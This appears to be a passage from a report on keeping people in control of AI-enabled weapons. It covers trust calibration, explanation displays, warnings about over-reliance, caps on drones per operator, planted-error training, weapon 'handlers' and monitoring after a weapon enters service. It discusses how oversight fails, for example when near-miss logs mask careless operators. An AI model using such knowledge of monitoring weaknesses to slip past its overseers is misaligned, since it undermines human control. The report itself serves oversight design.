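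Industry has its own reasons to want more trust in these systems. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) describes a drone-defence panel where Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the weapons company Epirus, said that airmen with only seconds to respond must trust their system enough to press the button. Hiatt expects people to start inside the decision loop and eventually move outside it.

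Research programmes have paid less attention to the operators. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, found that few US military programmes on AI or autonomy studied trust between people and machines directly. Most tried to build trust into systems through features such as explainability and reliability. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran one exception, Air Combat Evolution, which explored ways to measure pilots' trust in AI during dogfights. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argue that commanders must know enough about AI to challenge it as well as work with it.

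Simulator training can calibrate pilots' trust in an aircraft or only raise it, depending on the conditions simulated. If the aircraft always performs well, pilots learn only to rely on it. If the simulator includes jamming, bad weather and software errors, they can also learn when not to rely on it. Hiatt is right that hesitation can be fatal when drones are seconds away, but the Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to react quickly and trust their system, and they shot down friendly aircraft.

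### Showing confidence and reasons

An operator who sees only a recommendation can't tell whether it is well founded or a guess. Designers can also display the software's reasons, its confidence or both.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions by comparing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle. Software recommended one of the two and was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, the display also showed how the software calculated its scores and which conditions, such as rain, it took into account. With this information, students decided about a second faster, and their average workload rating fell from 4.5 to 4.2 on a ten-point scale.

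Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with AI advice that was also right 75% of the time. Participants saw either written explanations, the AI's separate assessments from the photographs and from the technical specifications, both, or neither.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people verbal logic questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test. The AI's advice was right 60% of the time, and one group also saw explanations written by a language model.

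| Experiment | What the display added | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tatasciore and colleagues | Calculations behind the advice | 86% → 91% | 72% → 73% |
| Mishra and colleagues | Separate assessments | 70% → 75% | 42% → 36% |
| Mishra and colleagues | Written explanations | 70% → 75% | 40% → 38% |
| Cohen and colleagues | Written explanations | 63% → 89% | 28% → 48% |

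In the first experiment, the extra information improved accuracy almost entirely because students accepted more of the good advice. Judging from the figures, they made the right choice in 86.5% of missions with the extra information and 82.5% with the recommendations alone. They had been right in about 83% of their practice missions, when they had no advice, so the recommendations alone seem to have added little.

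In the second experiment, revealing more of the AI's workings mostly raised trust. People who saw both the explanations and the separate assessments accepted 77% of right advice and 65% of wrong advice, compared with 68% and 56% for people who saw neither. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice barely changed.

The harm occurred when the separate assessments agreed. People then overrode only 25% of wrong advice, down from 37.5%, although the advice was no more accurate than when the assessments conflicted. The agreement was weak evidence because both assessments came from the same AI model. A targeting display could mislead an operator in the same way by showing that the camera and the radar both indicate a rocket launcher when one program has interpreted both. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate assessments only when they conflict, though people in their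 experiment who saw a conflict did not act on it.

The logic questions had the best result, probably because readers could check each explanation against the question. Even so, people left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 people solved visual puzzles. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%. Adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

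A targeting display should therefore give the operator evidence to check, such as the relevant part of the image and the date of the newest photograph. But checking takes time, and operators may skip it if the software is usually right. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, in which a more transparent display helped people reject wrong advice from less reliable software but not from highly reliable software.

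Confidence labels have a similar weakness. About half of Tatasciore's students also saw whether the software was "highly" confident (90% likely to be right) or "somewhat" confident (60%). The labels were accurate but brought no overall benefit. When the software was highly confident, students accepted more of its correct advice but caught only 64% of its errors, compared with 74% when it was somewhat confident. A weapon's labels would often be less accurate than these, since classifiers can assign high confidence to wrong answers.

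### Warning people when they rely on the machine too much

A reliability display that is always on adds to the operator's work, according to *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, and people may stop noticing it. Adaptive trust calibration instead warns operators only when they seem to be relying on the machine too much or too little.

*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) tested this with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, people could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine the picture themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather but only 50% in a storm, and an on-screen indicator showed the drop. During the storm, people who examined the pictures themselves were right about 86% of the time, but the control group, which got no warnings, chose to examine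 them at only 22% of the checkpoints.

Other groups got a warning when they kept choosing the automatic inspection. A written message, "This choice might not be a good idea", raised the share of manual checks to 63%. A warning sign, a sound and a cartoon face had less effect. Accuracy in the storm was 72% with the written message and 60% without any warning. The differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant, but these two are close to what the change in behaviour predicts:

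0.63 × 86% + 0.37 × 50% ≈ 73%

0.22 × 86% + 0.78 × 50% ≈ 58%

The experiment had fewer than 30 people in each group, which was probably too few to confirm the gain. The analysis also left out 78 of the 194 participants, who had flown off course and run out of time. Okamura and Yamada did not measure workload, but they expected a manual check to take 15 seconds and an automatic one 10.

The experimenters knew when the software had become worse than a person because they had arranged for this to happen. A weapon could give a similar warning when a light meter or jamming detector shows that the weapon is outside the conditions it was tested in, but a new kind of decoy would not trigger one.

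### Asking for the person's judgement first

People who see a recommendation first may interpret the evidence to fit it. To prevent this, designers can show the operator the image and record the operator's answer before revealing the software's recommendation.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes two experiments in which people reached verdicts from witness testimony. When the AI's assessment was wrong, people who judged before seeing it were more accurate than people who judged afterwards. When the assessment was right, people who saw it first appeared to do better in one experiment, but the difference was not significant in the larger second experiment. Kahn and colleagues also had West Point cadets answer before seeing advice, and the cadets seldom switched to wrong advice.

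The main drawback of having people answer before they see the AI's choice is that they may stick with their first answer. The puzzle solvers in Cohen's study answered first and knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet they were only 50% accurate after seeing its choice. The more confident they were at first, the less likely they were to adopt a conflicting answer from the AI.

The method also takes time, because the operator has to examine every target fully, so a crew with seconds to stop a missile could not use it. To save time, armed forces could ask for a first judgement on every target near civilians and on a random sample of the rest. Withholding the recommendation altogether would probably be worse. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* that people choosing uncrewed vehicles were faster and more accurate with recommendations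 than without.

### Limiting the attack and allowing people to call it off

Limits on where and for how long a weapon may attack protect people even when nobody is watching. They reduce the risk that the commander's picture of the area goes out of date during the flight. Suppose civilian vehicles enter an empty area at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that at least one enters during a flight of t hours is:

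1 − exp(−t/2)

This is 8% for a 10-minute flight and 39% for an hour-long one. Shorter flights also miss more targets. If a military vehicle arrives once an hour on average, a 10-minute flight has a 15% chance of meeting one, compared with 63% for an hour-long flight. Six short flights would search for just as long and allow a new check of the area before each, but they would need more drones or more recoveries, and someone to do the checks. Experiments with volunteers can't show whether a weapon would keep to such limits, because that depends on its clock and navigation.

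The ability to call off an attack helps when somebody notices an error after launch, but there may be little time to use it. A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers its last kilometre in 33 seconds and its last 300 metres in 10. An operator who takes 8 seconds to notice a bus and 5 to decide can stop the attack if the bus appears when the drone is a kilometre away, but not when it is 300 metres away.

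Designers have to decide what a drone does when its communications are jammed. If a drone attacks unless it receives a command to stop, nobody can stop it once the enemy jams the link. If it attacks only while it keeps receiving permission, bystanders are safer, but the enemy can defeat it with a jammer. Armed forces that want their drones to work despite jamming will often prefer the first option, so tight limits on where and for how long the drones can operate become more important.

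### How many machines one person can supervise

A cap on the number of weapons per operator addresses the errors that people let through because they are short of time. Suppose each drone sends the operator four doubtful targets an hour, at random moments, and a proper check takes two minutes. If s is the time per check and b is the share of time the operator is busy, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before a check begins:

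average wait = s × b / [2(1 − b)]

| Drones per operator | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 40 seconds |
| 5 | 67% | 2 minutes |
| 7 | 93% | 14 minutes |

Going from five drones to seven adds 40% to the work but makes the wait seven times as long. A real operator would probably hurry the checks instead of leaving drones circling for 14 minutes. Capping operators at five drones is expensive, because they would be idle a third of the time and the force would have to train more of them. Even five may be too many if the drones fly together, since they may all find the same convoy at once. The students in Tatasciore's study handled one mission at a time, so their workload ratings don't show how people cope with several.

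Designers could ease the cap by sending people only the doubtful cases. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy in a second puzzle experiment would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5% if the AI's answer had stood whenever its confidence was high enough, and the person's answer otherwise. In a weapon, though, nobody would then check the AI's most confident errors.

### Practising with deliberate errors

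Operators get little practice at catching errors when errors are rare. Instructors can add wrong recommendations to an exercise and then tell operators which ones they missed. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested a version of this with 24 people supervising a simulated industrial process. Those who had experienced rare software failures during training later checked the software's advice more thoroughly than the others, but the training did not entirely remove the risk of missing errors.

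An armed force can also use planted errors to measure how often its operators accept wrong advice, which determines the joint error rate. If an operator catches 30 of 40 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between about 60% and 87%.

The errors that instructors plant in training must resemble real ones, or operators will learn to spot the planted errors instead. Too many planted errors could also teach operators to reject good advice, so instructors should tell them the system's real error rate and score them on both accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice. Planting errors during live operations would keep operators alert, as fake weapons in X-ray images do for airport screeners, but the system would have to make it impossible to attack a planted target.

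### People as handlers of opaque systems

These remedies assume that people interact with machines through a screen. Wood starts before that interaction, with systems whose workings nobody can fully follow. Wood proposes that soldiers act as handlers of such systems, as they do with combat dogs, rather than as users of a tool. Roff and Danks had also suggested specialist handlers, but Wood extends the role to the system's whole life.

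For Wood, familiarity matters more than transparency. A handler can sense when a dog is likely to misbehave without being able to explain how it decides, and a tank commander may feel that something is wrong with the vehicle before knowing what. Handlers of autonomous weapons should therefore be present while developers train the system. They should know its training data, see its mistakes, and try to trick or "break" it. After a mission, they should help technicians trace faults and have some say in retraining.

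The proposal also makes clear that the handler is responsible for what the system does. An officer may order an attack, but the handler must judge whether using the system would be lawful and halt the strike if it would not. Holding handlers responsible is fair only if they really can refuse and the makers have told them about known faults.

Wood argues from analogy and does not report a trial. *Multi-device trust transfer* gives some support to the idea that practice helps. It reports that a person who repeats the same task with a system comes to trust it about as much as its ability warrants. But Wood acknowledges that pet owners do not always predict their animals' behaviour as well as experts do, and that handlers also need some technical knowledge.

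An armed force could test handlers by asking them to predict before each trial whether the weapon will fail. Suppose a weapon fails in 10 of 100 trials, and its handler flags 20 trials as risky, including 7 of the 10 failures. Choosing 20 trials at random would catch about 2. Refusing the 20 flagged missions would reduce the failure rate from 10% to about 4%, but 13 of them would have succeeded.

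A software update may undo this familiarity. Through change control, the handler learns that the software is different, but not how its behavior has changed. Suppose an update raises the failure rate at dusk from 2% to 15%. Ten practice runs at dusk would have an 80% chance of revealing at least one failure, but the handler doesn't know that dusk is the problem. Ten runs in each of 20 conditions would take 200 runs per update. Handlers could avoid some of these runs by replaying recordings of scenes in which the old version failed. Updating less often would also help, but it would leave the weapon vulnerable to new jamming for longer.

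Unlike dogs, which each have their own bad habits, identical weapons share the same faults. Wood recognises that a mistake can spread across many networked weapons, and concludes that handlers must stay closely involved. Pooling the handlers' experience would help more. If a fault appears once in 1,000 encounters, a handler who has seen 100 encounters has only about a 10% chance of having met it. If fifty such handlers share their records, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them has. Because the weapons share software, one handler's discovery can then protect the whole fleet.

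The comparison with dogs is weakest when one person directs many machines. A handler can be familiar with the software in 50 drones, since it is the same in all of them, but can't watch 50 places at once. The handler then has to judge before launch whether the place, time and targets suit the weapon. Wood's proposal is therefore most convincing when a handler directs only a few weapons and they change slowly.

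Familiarity also has a drawback, because people grow attached to machines. Wood cites a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a bomb-disposal robot. One suggested remedy is to pair handlers with the software rather than the vehicle, so that they can treat the vehicle as expendable.

### Monitoring in service

Handlers' impressions and test results both go out of date, so somebody has to keep measuring the weapon's performance after it enters service. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Operators correct single outputs as they appear. Developers study results over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system if it drifts. Compliance officers enforce the rules and contracts.

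Records should include near misses, such as a wrong recommendation that an operator rejected or an attack that somebody called off. Near misses can reveal a fault before it kills anyone, but a fall in their number may mean that operators are catching fewer errors. Suppose the software makes 50 errors. If operators catch 80% of them, there are 40 near misses and 10 wrong attacks. If the operators become careless and catch only 40%, the log will contain 20 near misses, while wrong attacks rise to 30. A commander who looks only at the log would think that safety had improved. Planting errors to test the operators can expose the decline, as can reviewing randomly chosen attacks.

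Armed forces also need to decide in advance how far performance can fall before they act. If a weapon made errors in 1% of its trials, reviewers who examine 300 encounters in service would expect to find about three errors.

| Rule | Chance of acting if the rate is still 1% | Chance of acting if it has risen to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Act at 5 or more errors | 18% | 95% |
| Act at 8 or more errors | 1% | 68% |

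A low error threshold catches most real declines in performance but often raises false alarms, while a high one misses nearly a third of the declines. An armed force could therefore use both, ordering new trials at five errors and suspending the weapon at eight. Someone outside the unit that depends on the weapon should make that decision, because the unit may have no replacement.

Reviewers also have to compare results separately for each condition. If they find that the weapon has become worse only at dusk, commanders can keep using it by day while testers repeat the dusk trials.
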